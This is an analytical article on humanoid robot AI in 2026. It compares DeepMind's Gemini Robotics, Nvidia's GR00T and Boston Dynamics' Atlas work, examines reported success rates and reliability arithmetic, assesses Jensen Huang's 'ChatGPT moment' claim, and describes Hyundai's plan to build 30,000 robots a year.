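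Sorting failures by cause also helps, because more demonstrations of grasping will do little for a robot that keeps picking up the wrong part. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests a small robot arm, separates semantic failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from failures in grasping or placement.

Other faults appear only after days of use. In October 2026 Figure had its newest humanoid walk on a treadmill for nine days, hoping to keep it going until something broke. It covered about 560 kilometers in 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The robot averaged 2.6 kilometers an hour, a slow walk, and drew its power from a cable. The test was demanding for the legs but did not test the batteries or the hands.

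### Large behavior models, Gemini Robotics and GR00T

The three best-known lines of work use similar ingredients in different ways.

| | Large behavior models | Gemini Robotics | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute | Google DeepMind | Nvidia |
| Humanoid in the tests described here | Atlas | Apollo 2 | Unitree G1 |
| Training material | Teleoperation, real and simulated | Teleoperation, video, simulation | Motion capture, simulation, real demonstrations |
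| Newest version in late 2026 | Continuing research on Atlas | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | GR00T N1.7 |

With large behavior models, developers train one network on many tasks instead of a separate network for each. Boston Dynamics combines recordings from Atlas, from a test stand with only Atlas's upper body, and from Toyota's own robots. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota team, compared such models with networks trained on a single task. The trials were blind and in random order, to keep experimenters from unknowingly placing objects more conveniently for the model they wanted to win. The models with broad training succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. The study was not about Atlas, but it is the best support for Boston Dynamics' approach.

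DeepMind builds its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini, its general AI model, and wants them to work on any robot. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that version 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one type of robot to another. Version 2 extended control from the upper body to a whole humanoid. On Apollo 2, made by the American company Apptronik, it followed an instruction to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf by walking to a table, picking up the can and carrying it to the shelves. DeepMind admits that its robots still have to get faster. The version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Boston Dynamics has agreed with DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models on Atlas, so their two lines of work may eventually merge.

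*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest version of Gemini Robotics on November 10, 2026. DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to help train it. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) explains that Argon builds a simulated copy of a real scene from images and generates thousands of varied practice runs in it. Argon also examines videos of failed attempts, suggests causes and tests possible fixes.

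Nvidia, the AI chip company, designed GR00T as a general starting point that robot makers can adapt to their own machines. Researchers can replace its "action head", the part of the network that outputs movements, with their own. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes two sources of artificial training data. Isaac Sim is a conventional simulator that calculates motion from physical equations. Cosmos is a family of world models, which are networks that learn to generate realistic video of how a scene will develop. Cosmos can easily produce a warehouse with different lighting or clutter, but its videos contain no information about forces. Even if a generated video of a hand lifting a box looks convincing, it doesn't show how hard a real hand should squeeze.

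The newest generation is Cosmos 3. Some researchers now use world models to control robots directly. *HWAM* (2026), for example, is a humanoid model that predicts what will happen next and how the robot will move together. The theory is that a network that can predict a movement's effects can choose better movements.

### How often the robots succeed

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over its earlier model, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so an increase from 40 to 80 percent would count as 100. The results that 智东西 lists for single tasks vary far more:

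| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging mug down and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

This is fast progress, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page overstates it by promising "human-level dexterity", since most adults can fold trousers nearly every time. In July, Parada still described human-level dexterity as a goal.

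DeepMind's most relevant test for factories was on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container, much the same job Hyundai has in mind for Atlas. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model had improved a great deal after a few weeks of extra training and performed only slightly worse when it moved to the real line. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the test or the robot's speed. A robot that takes a minute over each bracket would be of little use even if it made no mistakes. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) says the project is still a proof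 of concept.

Nvidia makes GR00T N1.7 available for download, so outside researchers have been able to test it. In *ODE Policy*, a Unitree G1 had to walk to a toy on the floor, squat, pick it up, stand and put it into a box on a sofa. A second task combined walking with a precise grasp. *ODE Policy* trained GR00T on 90 demonstrations of each task and gave it 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 35 percent of attempts at one task and 30 percent at the other. With the paper's own action head in place of Nvidia's, the rates were 60 and 70 percent. Overall, the modified version succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts and the original in 13, a difference that would rarely arise by chance, though 40 attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely.

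*VioLA* (2026) ran a harder test, using tasks for which the models had received no specific training. A humanoid had five attempts at each of seven tasks, such as turning a chair, closing a laptop and pushing a toy duck. The VioLA model, which learns from data about human movement, succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts. GR00T N1.7 failed every attempt, and a third model, Ψ₀, succeeded three times, always with the chair. VioLA also failed all five attempts at an eighth task, which lowers its success rate from 89 to 78 percent. With so few tasks, the results depend heavily on which ones are chosen.

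The zero for GR00T looks worse than it is, because Nvidia expects users to train the model for their own robot and task, and researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the rival they compare it with. Still, the two experiments fit the press coverage of Gemini Robotics 2. An article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* notes that AI models cannot yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Generalization is improving, but a factory should still expect to collect demonstrations for each new job.

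Much less evidence is available for Atlas. Boston Dynamics published an uncut video of the Spot Workshop job, which shows that Atlas can complete the whole sequence but not how often it succeeds. *HuMBLE* (2026), a study of learning from human motion, used both Atlas and the Unitree G1. The researchers plan to release the G1 data, but the Atlas data are proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Atlas handles parts more reliably than Apollo 2 or the G1.

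### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as finding the right bracket, gripping it and lifting it clear of the others, and the robot succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure spoils the job, the chance of completing it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A robot that needs 72 seconds for the job can attempt it 400 times in an eight-hour shift.

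| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | Failures in 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 257 |
| 99% | 82% | 73 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 8 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 1 |

If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, 73 failures take almost two and a half hours of the shift. With a 99.9 percent success rate per step, the fixes take about a quarter of an hour. The actual number of spoiled jobs could be lower than in the table because failures tend to cluster. For example, a badly lit bin may cause trouble at several steps in a row.

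The ability to recover from mistakes matters as much as skill. If a robot makes a mistake on one step in 100 but notices and corrects nine out of ten of them, its effective success rate is 99.9 percent per step, and its failures fall from 73 to 8 per shift. The recovery demonstrations at Boston Dynamics and the progress checks by DeepMind's reasoning model are both meant to give robots this ability.

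The significance of the 96 percent success rate from Mercedes-Benz depends heavily on what DeepMind counted. If it counted complete jobs, the robot would fail 16 times in 400 jobs, which one worker could probably manage alongside other duties. If it counted individual brackets and a container holds 20, the robot would fill only 44 percent of containers without a mistake.

High reliability also takes a long time to prove. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure, so testers need about 300 flawless attempts to be reasonably confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. Twenty flawless attempts, a typical number in research, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

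### Why there is so little robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had been recording the joint positions and camera views of robots at work. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read. One of the largest collections of robot data belongs to the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, whose Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learned from over 100,000 hours of real-world movement, according to a reference in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). That is about 7,500 times fewer hours. The comparison is rough because an hour of video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of that data consists of nearly identical images.

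Robot data are also expensive. Demonstrating all 100,000 hours would take 50 people a year of full-time work, and the robots, space and repairs would add to the cost. Recordings from one robot may be of limited use for another with different arms. But the cost of each new task may fall. The Toyota Research Institute told Toyota's press service that large behavior models need fewer and fewer demonstrations as they get stronger, which fits the results of its blind trials.

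Video of people is the cheapest alternative, since the internet is full of it. *ATLAS* (Ren, Yao, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents software, unrelated to Boston Dynamics' robot of the same name, that learns a task from a single human video. The researchers used no robot demonstrations and did not fine-tune a pretrained vision-language-action model. In an outdoor test, a humanoid went down a staircase, missed the bag of chips it was meant to fetch, tried again and brought it back up.

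Human video does not record how hard a hand presses, and a human body can do things that a robot's cannot. *HuMI* (2026) shows how much the second problem matters. Without using a robot, people demonstrated how to kneel on one knee and pick up a ring while watching a preview of how the humanoid's body would move. A robot trained on demonstrations made without the preview succeeded only once in ten attempts and often knelt with one leg splayed out. When the demonstrations recorded only the path of the hands, the robot failed every time.

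Nvidia and DeepMind emphasize simulation as the remedy. It produces unlimited practice and works very well for balance, but somebody still has to build accurate models of the parts, and errors in those models carry over to the robot.

A large fleet could solve the problem in the long run. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 100,000 hours in less than a week. Tesla has a similar plan for Optimus, and Boston Dynamics promises that customers will be able to share learned behaviors across a fleet and introduce new tasks in less than a day. But a thousand robots that sort the same brackets all week will produce mostly similar recordings. The useful recordings are the few in which something goes wrong and a person steps in to correct it. A company also has to sell or deploy the robots first, and few factories will want a thousand that are still learning the job.

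## Was Jensen Huang right that robotics had its "ChatGPT moment"?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more optimistic about robots than the evidence on their training justified. In a press release on January 5, 2026, the day Atlas walked on stage, he declared that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks millions of ordinary people were using a technology that had mostly interested specialists. Huang was claiming that robots had reached the same point.

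### Around the corner, nearly here, here

Huang had already said at CES in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for "general robotics" was "just around the corner". In a clip of that speech on Dailymotion, he expects "very rapid breakthroughs" over the next several years, a looser forecast than the slogan suggests.

A year later he made the stronger claim twice in writing, once in the press release on robotics and once in a separate Nvidia statement. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that in the statement he said the moment for physical AI had come and that robotaxis were among the first to benefit. Physical AI is the industry's name for AI that acts in the physical world through robots and vehicles, so the claim in the statement could be true of cars even if useful humanoids were still years away.

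The keynote on the same day was more cautious, with the line that the moment for physical AI "is nearly here, but the challenge is clear", because real training data are slow and costly to collect. The line came from the narrator of a promotional video, according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, although Fortune attributes it to Huang. Huang himself used "fully here" only for self-driving cars, and introduced other robots, including humanoids, as the next stage. Even for cars this was generous, since Axios notes that Nvidia did not plan to test a robotaxi service with a partner until 2027.

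### Where the $50 trillion comes from

Huang expects factories and warehouses to change most. In January 2025, NVIDIA (2025) quoted him as saying that physical AI would revolutionize "the $50 trillion manufacturing and logistics industries" and that everything that moves would become robotic. TelecomTV's *Humanoid robots take centre stage at CES 2026* (2026) repeated the $50 trillion figure. According to a video in the 2026 keynote, a worsening labor shortage makes automation more necessary than ever.

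The $50 trillion figure is older than the quotation, and its meaning has changed several times. In June 2024, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, NVIDIA wrote of a "$50 trillion industrial digitization shift". Later that month Huang presented the figure to shareholders as a new opportunity, according to 24/7 Wall Street's *NVIDIA's CEO Forecasts New $50 Trillion Opportunity* (2024). In January 2025 it was the size of two industries, and by March it was an opportunity again, in NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025). Huang used the figure again in May 2026 and included roads and cities, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang on why ‘agentic’ will rewire a $50 trillion economy* (2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia is dreaming of trillion-dollar datacentres with millions of GPUs* describes a slide that covered two billion cameras, 10 million factories and two billion vehicles. NVIDIA's Rev Lebaredian added a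 future billion humanoids.

Nvidia did not explain the calculation in any of these statements. Macrotrends' *World Manufacturing Output* puts the value added by the world's manufacturers at $16.6 trillion in 2024, about a third of Huang's figure. Value added is what remains of a company's sales after it pays for materials and parts. If a car maker buys $20,000 of parts and sells the car for $30,000, it adds $10,000. If the same proportion held for all manufacturers, their combined sales would be about $50 trillion. Nvidia may have arrived at its number this way, but combined sales count the same steel again each time one company sells it to the next, and they would leave none of the $50 trillion for logistics.

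The $50 trillion figure describes the industries that might buy robots and gives little indication of how much they would spend on them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that robots, cars and drones together bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year. That is 0.02 percent of $50 trillion and about 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue of roughly $303 billion.

### What Nvidia sells to robot makers

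Huang told the CES audience that physical AI needs three computers. One trains the neural network, one simulates the world where the robot practices, and one runs the trained network inside the robot. Nvidia makes all three and gives away much of the software that runs on them.

| What a robot maker needs | What Nvidia offers | How Nvidia earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data-center computers | Sells the chips and systems |
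| Simulation and testing | Omniverse, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab | Simulation needs powerful Nvidia chips |
| A computer in the robot | Jetson Thor and the smaller T4000 | Sells the modules |
| A model to start from | GR00T and Cosmos | Free, but customers need computers to adapt and run them |

The T4000 went on sale at CES for $1,999 each in orders of 1,000. It has 64 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 70 watts, about as much as an incandescent bulb, which matters because the robots run on batteries. At that price, a million robots a year would bring Nvidia only about $2 billion. Nvidia can probably earn more from the computing that robot makers need for training and simulation, and free models encourage more companies to start making robots.

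Lebaredian told Fortune that Nvidia's strategy is to supply "picks and shovels", like the merchants who made money in gold rushes whether or not their customers found gold. Boston Dynamics, for example, has built Jetson Thor into Atlas, so Nvidia can profit from the robot even though it will use Google DeepMind's models. Huang said at CES that customers could take as much or as little of the technology as they liked, and asked them only to "use a little bit of NVIDIA wherever you can".

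The partners in the CES press release included Boston Dynamics, the construction-machine maker Caterpillar, the robot-arm maker Franka Robotics, LG Electronics and the humanoid makers Humanoid, NEURA Robotics and AgiBot. By March the list also included Figure, Agility and 1X. A second press release from NVIDIA (2026) added FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA, which together have more than two million industrial robots installed. Nvidia will therefore still have customers if factories prefer ordinary arms to humanoids. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huang extended the company's work with Hyundai around Atlas in June. *Nvidia CEO says company is working with LG on humanoid robots* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia is working with LG on motors.

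Nvidia would lose some of this business if robot makers designed their own chips, as Tesla does, or bought them elsewhere. At CES, Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, launched the Dragonwing IQ10, a rival chip for humanoids and mobile robots. Constellation Research says Qualcomm aims to supply the energy-efficient "brain" for robots that move around by themselves. Qualcomm's partners include Figure, KUKA, the Chinese humanoid maker Booster and VinMotion. Figure and KUKA appear on both companies' lists, so a place on either list is weak evidence that a robot maker has committed to one supplier.

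All this gives Huang a reason to announce the moment early. If robot makers believe it has come, they will buy Nvidia's computers now, and Nvidia will be paid whether or not the robots work.

### The best case for Huang, and the doubts

Huang's claim is easier to defend if it is about developers rather than the public. Engineers who wanted to teach a robot a second job once had to start almost from scratch. Now they can download a general model and adapt it with some demonstrations, and the Toyota Research Institute's blind trials suggest that this reduces the data needed. Language software went through a similar change shortly before ChatGPT.

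Huang also answers the objection that the world is too varied for any training set to cover. He told the CES audience that a self-driving car cannot have seen every possible situation, but most strange situations consist of familiar parts, so a model that can reason can break them down and deal with each part. In a factory, a robot that has never found a bracket under a fallen lid might still know how to lift a lid and how to pick up a bracket. Robots can practice skills they lack in simulation, so a company can partly make up for the shortage of robot data by buying more computing power.

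This is a serious argument, but it is more about how a robot could plan a job than how reliably the robot would do it. Even the Mercedes-Benz that Huang presented does not rely on Nvidia's reasoning AI alone. It has a second, conventional driving system, and a safety program switches to it when the AI's confidence is low. No one has a comparable backup for picking up arbitrary objects. A humanoid can stop and call for help more easily than a car on a highway can, but a robot that frequently stops saves little labor.

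Before the show, analysts at CCS Insight, quoted by TelecomTV, wrote that humanoids need "significant progress in general-purpose AI models" that can learn from the world and interact with it, and they considered robots far from a commercial reality. Research results since then mostly support them, including GR00T N1.7's failures on unfamiliar tasks in the *VioLA* experiment. Nvidia said in March that its next model, GR00T N2, would succeed at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading competitors. That would be a large advance, but if competitors succeeded at 20 percent of such tasks, doubling that rate would still mean failing at 60 percent.

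Fortune questioned the comparison itself. Its article tracked how the claim changed from "around the corner" to "nearly here" and then "here", and noted that the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before the public noticed them. OpenAI's achievement was to make one easy to use. Nvidia cannot do the same for robots by releasing better models, because other companies still have to build machines that are safe, reliable and affordable.

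One attendee told Scientific American that the innovation was real but "overhyped", and compared it to the excitement around 2010 over the Internet of Things, the idea of connecting everyday objects to the internet. One anonymous visitor's opinion is weak evidence, and the Internet of Things did partly succeed. Billions of devices eventually went online, though most do duller jobs than the early publicity promised. Jyoti Shah of the data-processing company ADP raised a more specific concern at a CES panel, warning that "hallucination in motion can be disastrous." A chatbot's invented answer is usually only an annoyance by comparison.

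### Does a factory robot need a human shape?

Huang's forecast also depends on which kind of robot factories buy. In his 2025 speech, he argued that only three kinds of robot can spread without changes to their surroundings. AI agents can use existing office computers, self-driving cars can use existing roads, and humanoids can work in places designed for people. He said robots on wheels or tracks "require special environments".

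Esteban Kolsky, an analyst at Constellation Research, takes the opposite view, calling humanoids "the worst possible path we can take". McKinsey's Alex Panas takes a middle position, expecting a mix of robot shapes.

The case against legs is strongest on a flat factory floor. A wheeled robot uses little energy to stay upright and does not collapse when somebody cuts its power. It also has fewer parts that can break. Suppose a humanoid has 23 large actuators, 12 of them in its legs, and each has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98²³, or about 37 percent. Replacing the legs with two equally reliable wheel motors leaves 13 actuators and lowers the chance to 23 percent. An arm bolted to the floor is simpler still, and most factories already have staff who can maintain one.

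Legs are more useful than wheels where there are stairs, cables on the floor or narrow gaps between machines. A wheeled robot also needs a wide or heavy base to lift a load to a high shelf without tipping over, while a person or a legged humanoid can lean back or take a step. A robot with arms and hands like ours can learn more easily from demonstrations and videos of people, but this advantage applies equally to a humanoid on wheels.

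Humanoids might eventually have a cost advantage too, because a manufacturer can make one general machine for hundreds of jobs in far larger numbers than a special machine for each job. But a factory that needs a robot only to move boxes between conveyors has little reason to pay for abilities it will never use.

Sales in 2026 have so far favored robots with simpler shapes. At a press event in Seoul in November, Nvidia's own head of robotics, Deepu Talla, said factories and warehouses had installed about ten times as many autonomous mobile robots in the past year as in the year before (권, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*). These are mostly wheeled vehicles that carry goods. If his figure is right, many workplaces evidently suit wheels already, which weakens Huang's argument that wheeled robots need special surroundings. The figure doesn't show whether wheels are enough for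 jobs such as fitting parts inside a car, which mobile robots don't attempt.

### How 2026 measures up

KiK recalls in *Jensen Huang Said 'The ChatGPT Moment for Physical AI Is Here.'* that ChatGPT had a million users within a week and 100 million within two months. Humanoids have had no comparable uptake. Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 by one industry count, though other counts differ. But ChatGPT's growth would be hard for any machine to match, because anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT for free, while somebody has to build, deliver and pay for every robot.

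Unsupervised work is a fairer measure. If the moment had come, thousands of humanoids should by now be working full shifts for paying customers, without an engineer beside them or a remote operator. They should cost less than the people or machines they replace, and their numbers should be growing quickly because customers order more after trying them.

The World Robot Conference in China in the summer of 2026 was a good place to look for such robots. Exhibitors had largely replaced dancing and somersaults with sorting, folding clothes and making coffee. But 刘 (2026), in *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路*, found that few machines worked steadily, engineers stood by to adjust them, and many applications still relied on teleoperation. Most buyers wanted humanoids for research, display or collecting data. Wang Xingxing of Unitree, who would gain much from factory orders, told the conference that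 robots had not spread widely in factories because they were less efficient than people and generalized poorly. 刘's article is otherwise favorable to Nvidia, which makes its description of the robots more convincing.

The Mercedes-Benz bracket trial is among the better evidence for Huang's claim, since it shows that a humanoid can do a real factory job, though so far only as a proof of concept.

Huang has not become more cautious. In March 2026 he said that "physical AI has arrived". 刘 traces that phrase to an Nvidia earnings call in August 2025, five months before Huang said "nearly here" in his CES keynote. In May he predicted that robots would operate entire production lines, with more robots managing them. 中国经营报's *黄仁勋称物理AI是下一波增长浪潮* (2026) reports that he called physical AI the next wave of growth at the June shareholder meeting. In an August interview, published in 量子位's *黄仁勋：不玩𝕏是我太内向，现在为AI必须站出来*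 (2026), he expected robotics to become Nvidia's next $100 billion market. That is about ten times what Nvidia now earns from all of physical AI, so even by his own forecast most of the growth is still to come.

Huang's robotics chief, Talla, was more precise in November, when he said that self-driving cars, mobile robots and simple picking by robot arms had entered early commercial use but general-purpose humanoids had not. He thinks robots' AI is not yet good enough for very precise work with five fingers, and that getting there will take considerable research. Before companies can deploy robots by the million, he said, they must make them more accurate across varied tasks, more reliable over many repetitions, safer and cheaper, and overcome people's unease around them.

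If "here" meant what it had meant for ChatGPT, Huang was therefore wrong about humanoids in January 2026, and his claim was still wrong in December. He was closer to the truth about vehicles and developer tools. Humanoids seem nearer the stage language models had reached in 2020, when OpenAI let developers try GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, more than two years before the chatbot appeared. Even then, GPT-3 was a little more adaptable than humanoids are now. It could often attempt a new task after reading a few examples, while a humanoid usually needs dozens of demonstrations and a new round of training.

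## What did Hyundai, Google and LG announce?

Hyundai, Google and LG promised to do more of the robot building themselves, while Nvidia can profit from robots that other companies build. The three companies published terms for few of their promises and didn't publish any contracts, so the last column of this table relies on how they described each arrangement. A contract would oblige a company to deliver or pay for something, a research agreement commits it only to working on a problem, and a plan can be dropped at any time.

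| Announcement | Who supplies what | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics on Atlas | Google DeepMind supplies AI models and researchers | Boston Dynamics | Research agreement |
| First Atlas fleets | Boston Dynamics supplies robots | Hyundai's RMAC and DeepMind | Deliveries scheduled for 2026, number not given |
| Actuators for Atlas | Hyundai Mobis | Boston Dynamics | Supply arrangement within the group |
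| Factory for 30,000 robots a year | Hyundai supplies money and a site | Boston Dynamics | Investment plan |
| Work on physical AI | Nvidia supplies computers and software | Hyundai and Boston Dynamics | Partnership, terms not given |
| CLOiD home robot | LG | Nobody yet | Demonstration |
| Two-legged humanoid (August 2026) | Nvidia supplies computer and AI, LG the body | LG | Memorandum of understanding |

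### Google DeepMind gets robots, Boston Dynamics gets AI

Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced a partnership on January 5, 2026. Hyundai is involved mainly as the owner of Boston Dynamics, although TelecomTV described the deal as one between Google and Hyundai. According to Boston Dynamics (2026), researchers at both companies will work on putting Gemini Robotics models into Atlas, starting with jobs in the car industry. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics said the company "needed a partner" to develop new vision-language-action models for a machine as complex as Atlas.

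The announcement does not specify a sum of money, an end date, the number of robots or who will own the resulting models. Boston Dynamics announced that customers had already "fully committed" to all its Atlas deployments for 2026. This may not reflect strong outside demand, because the only two recipients it named were Hyundai's own training center and its research partner DeepMind, and neither is an independent factory. Boston Dynamics did not disclose whether DeepMind was paying for its robots.

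DeepMind also works with Boston Dynamics' competitors. In July 2026, Parada thanked Apptronik and Agile Robots alongside Boston Dynamics for their support. Mercedes-Benz owns a stake in Apptronik, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. A rival car maker therefore has access to the same family of models. Hyundai will need better robots, better data or faster factory trials to get ahead of Mercedes-Benz. Boston Dynamics also has an alternative to DeepMind's models, since it developed its own large behavior models with Toyota's laboratory.

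The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* reports that Aaron Saunders, the former chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, joined DeepMind in November 2025, shortly before the partnership began. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said Saunders's new job was vice president of hardware engineering. Saunders should make the joint work easier, because he knows which movements Atlas's body can and cannot handle. He could also help DeepMind work with other robot makers or design its own hardware.

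Boston Dynamics later hired Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI and its voice assistant Alexa, as chief executive. He took over on October 7, 2026. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, writes that Prasad had to help Amazon catch up after ChatGPT appeared, and expects him to face a similar task at Boston Dynamics.

### The results so far are about Spot

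The partnership's clearest published result comes from the robot dog Spot, which photographs instruments on its rounds through industrial plants. In April 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presented a reasoning model that can read these instruments. For a pressure gauge, the model zooms in and marks the needle and the lines on the scale. It then runs a short piece of code to calculate where the needle lies between the lines, and gets the units from the text on the dial. If the needle is three quarters of the way from 0 to 8 bar, for example, the pressure is 6 bar.

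The previous robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, read 23 percent of the test instruments correctly. The new one read 86 percent, or 93 percent when it could zoom and run code. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.0 Flash already scored 67 percent, so much of the gain may come from progress in general-purpose models. Even at 93 percent, a robot checking 100 instruments would misread about seven, so plant operators would still want a person to check any alarming reading.

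Boston Dynamics' customers could use the new model almost immediately, because the company switched its inspection service, AIVI-Learning, to Gemini on April 8, 2026. The service also counts pallets, detects puddles and measures how full a tank is. Customers have to share their data to use it, though Boston Dynamics says it is the only recipient.

A better-known video, from a 2025 hackathon held before the partnership, shows Spot tidying a living room by picking up shoes and soda cans. Boston Dynamics says Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 could only choose from a short list of actions, such as going to a place, taking a picture or grasping an object. Spot's existing software did the walking and grasping. The engineers had to describe each action in detail, down to which camera to use when the robot was already holding something. They called the demonstration "an experimental step and not a hardened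 application".

Atlas needs more than this from DeepMind, because handling car parts requires a model that directly controls the robot's hands and body. DeepMind has shown such control on Apptronik's Apollo 2, including tying knots and sealing a plastic bag. Apollo 2 did those tasks with five-fingered hands that had 22 degrees of freedom each. Atlas's four-fingered hands have 13, so the model would probably have to learn different grips. This is manageable, since DeepMind's models adapt to new robots with fairly little data. But as of early December 2026, neither DeepMind nor Boston Dynamics appears to have published a result for Gemini Robotics on Atlas. Boston Dynamics still described itself as early in the formal partnership when it wrote about the living-room demonstration.

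### Hyundai's plan for 30,000 robots a year

Hyundai made by far the largest promises. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced a strategy for using robots in its factories, building them in large numbers and eventually supplying them to other companies. Together with the details in Axios and Boston Dynamics' press release, it gives this timetable:

| Year | What Hyundai and Boston Dynamics planned in January 2026 |
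|---|---|
| 2026 | Build the first product versions in Boston, open RMAC, supply RMAC and DeepMind |
| 2027 | Add other customers |
| 2028 | Be able to build 30,000 robots a year, start parts sequencing at the Metaplant |
| 2030 | Have Atlas assemble vehicle components |

The companies and the press describe the 30,000 figure slightly differently. Boston Dynamics wrote of a factory "capable of producing 30,000 robots per year" and gave neither a place nor a date. Axios reported that Hyundai would make 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year by 2028 at the Metaplant, its car factory near Savannah, Georgia. Axios's claim is stronger, because a factory can run far below its capacity and Boston Dynamics also makes two other robots, Spot and Stretch. A plant that could build 30,000 robots in 2028 might build only a few thousand Atlases that year.

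If all 30,000 robots were Atlases, the factory would have to build 120 a day for 250 working days a year. Hyundai Mobis would need to supply about 690,000 actuators a year for their bodies alone, or roughly 23 per robot.

Hyundai may also struggle to use so many robots itself. Boston Dynamics said in January that the group was preparing to deploy "tens of thousands" of its robots, and Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026) gives a later target of 25,000 Atlases. If each robot lasted three years, the minimum that Boston Dynamics designs for, Hyundai would need only about 8,300 new ones a year to keep 25,000 in use. After the first year or so, it would have to sell more than 21,000 robots a year to outside buyers to keep the factory busy.

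Hyundai plans to offer robots as a service, with customers paying a regular fee instead of buying them. This lets a cautious factory manager try Atlas without a large investment, but Hyundai has to pay for the robots upfront and bears more of the loss if they break down or customers return them. Hyundai also announced a robot "foundry". In the chip industry, a foundry manufactures other companies' designs, so Hyundai may want to build robots for outside firms as well.

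The widely quoted $26 billion covers all of Hyundai's planned investment in the United States. Axios describes it as "up to" that amount and lists a steel plant in Louisiana and more car production in Georgia among the projects. The total also includes the robot factory, but Hyundai did not give the factory's share in the January announcements. Headlines that present the whole sum as an investment in robots are therefore misleading.

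Atlas is supposed to learn a job at the Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) before doing it on a production line. Robots can drop parts there without delaying car production, and engineers can record the failures for further training. Hyundai also wants to use data from its working factories so that robots can practice at RMAC on problems that occur on the line. The center had opened by late September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique.

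Hyundai's strategy is less specific about Nvidia. It includes partnerships to help develop Hyundai's robots, but sets no targets for those partnerships. The most concrete part is the Nvidia computer inside Atlas, which can run models from Boston Dynamics or DeepMind.

### One group as supplier, manufacturer and customer

Hyundai Mobis will make the actuators, Boston Dynamics will build the robots, and Hyundai's car factories will use them. The car maker Kia and the logistics company Hyundai Glovis also have roles in the strategy. Few of Boston Dynamics' rivals have so much of this chain within one group, though Tesla has a similar arrangement for Optimus.

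The biggest advantage is that Atlas's first customer, Hyundai, owns the robot's maker and so has reason to be patient. An outside factory might cancel its order if Atlas kept dropping brackets. Hyundai's engineers can also change the factory to suit the robot, for example by asking for a shallower bin if Atlas has trouble with a deep one. If an actuator wears out early, Mobis can inspect it without negotiating over confidential designs. Axios describes Hyundai's bet as combining Boston Dynamics' knowledge of robots with the group's experience in mass production.

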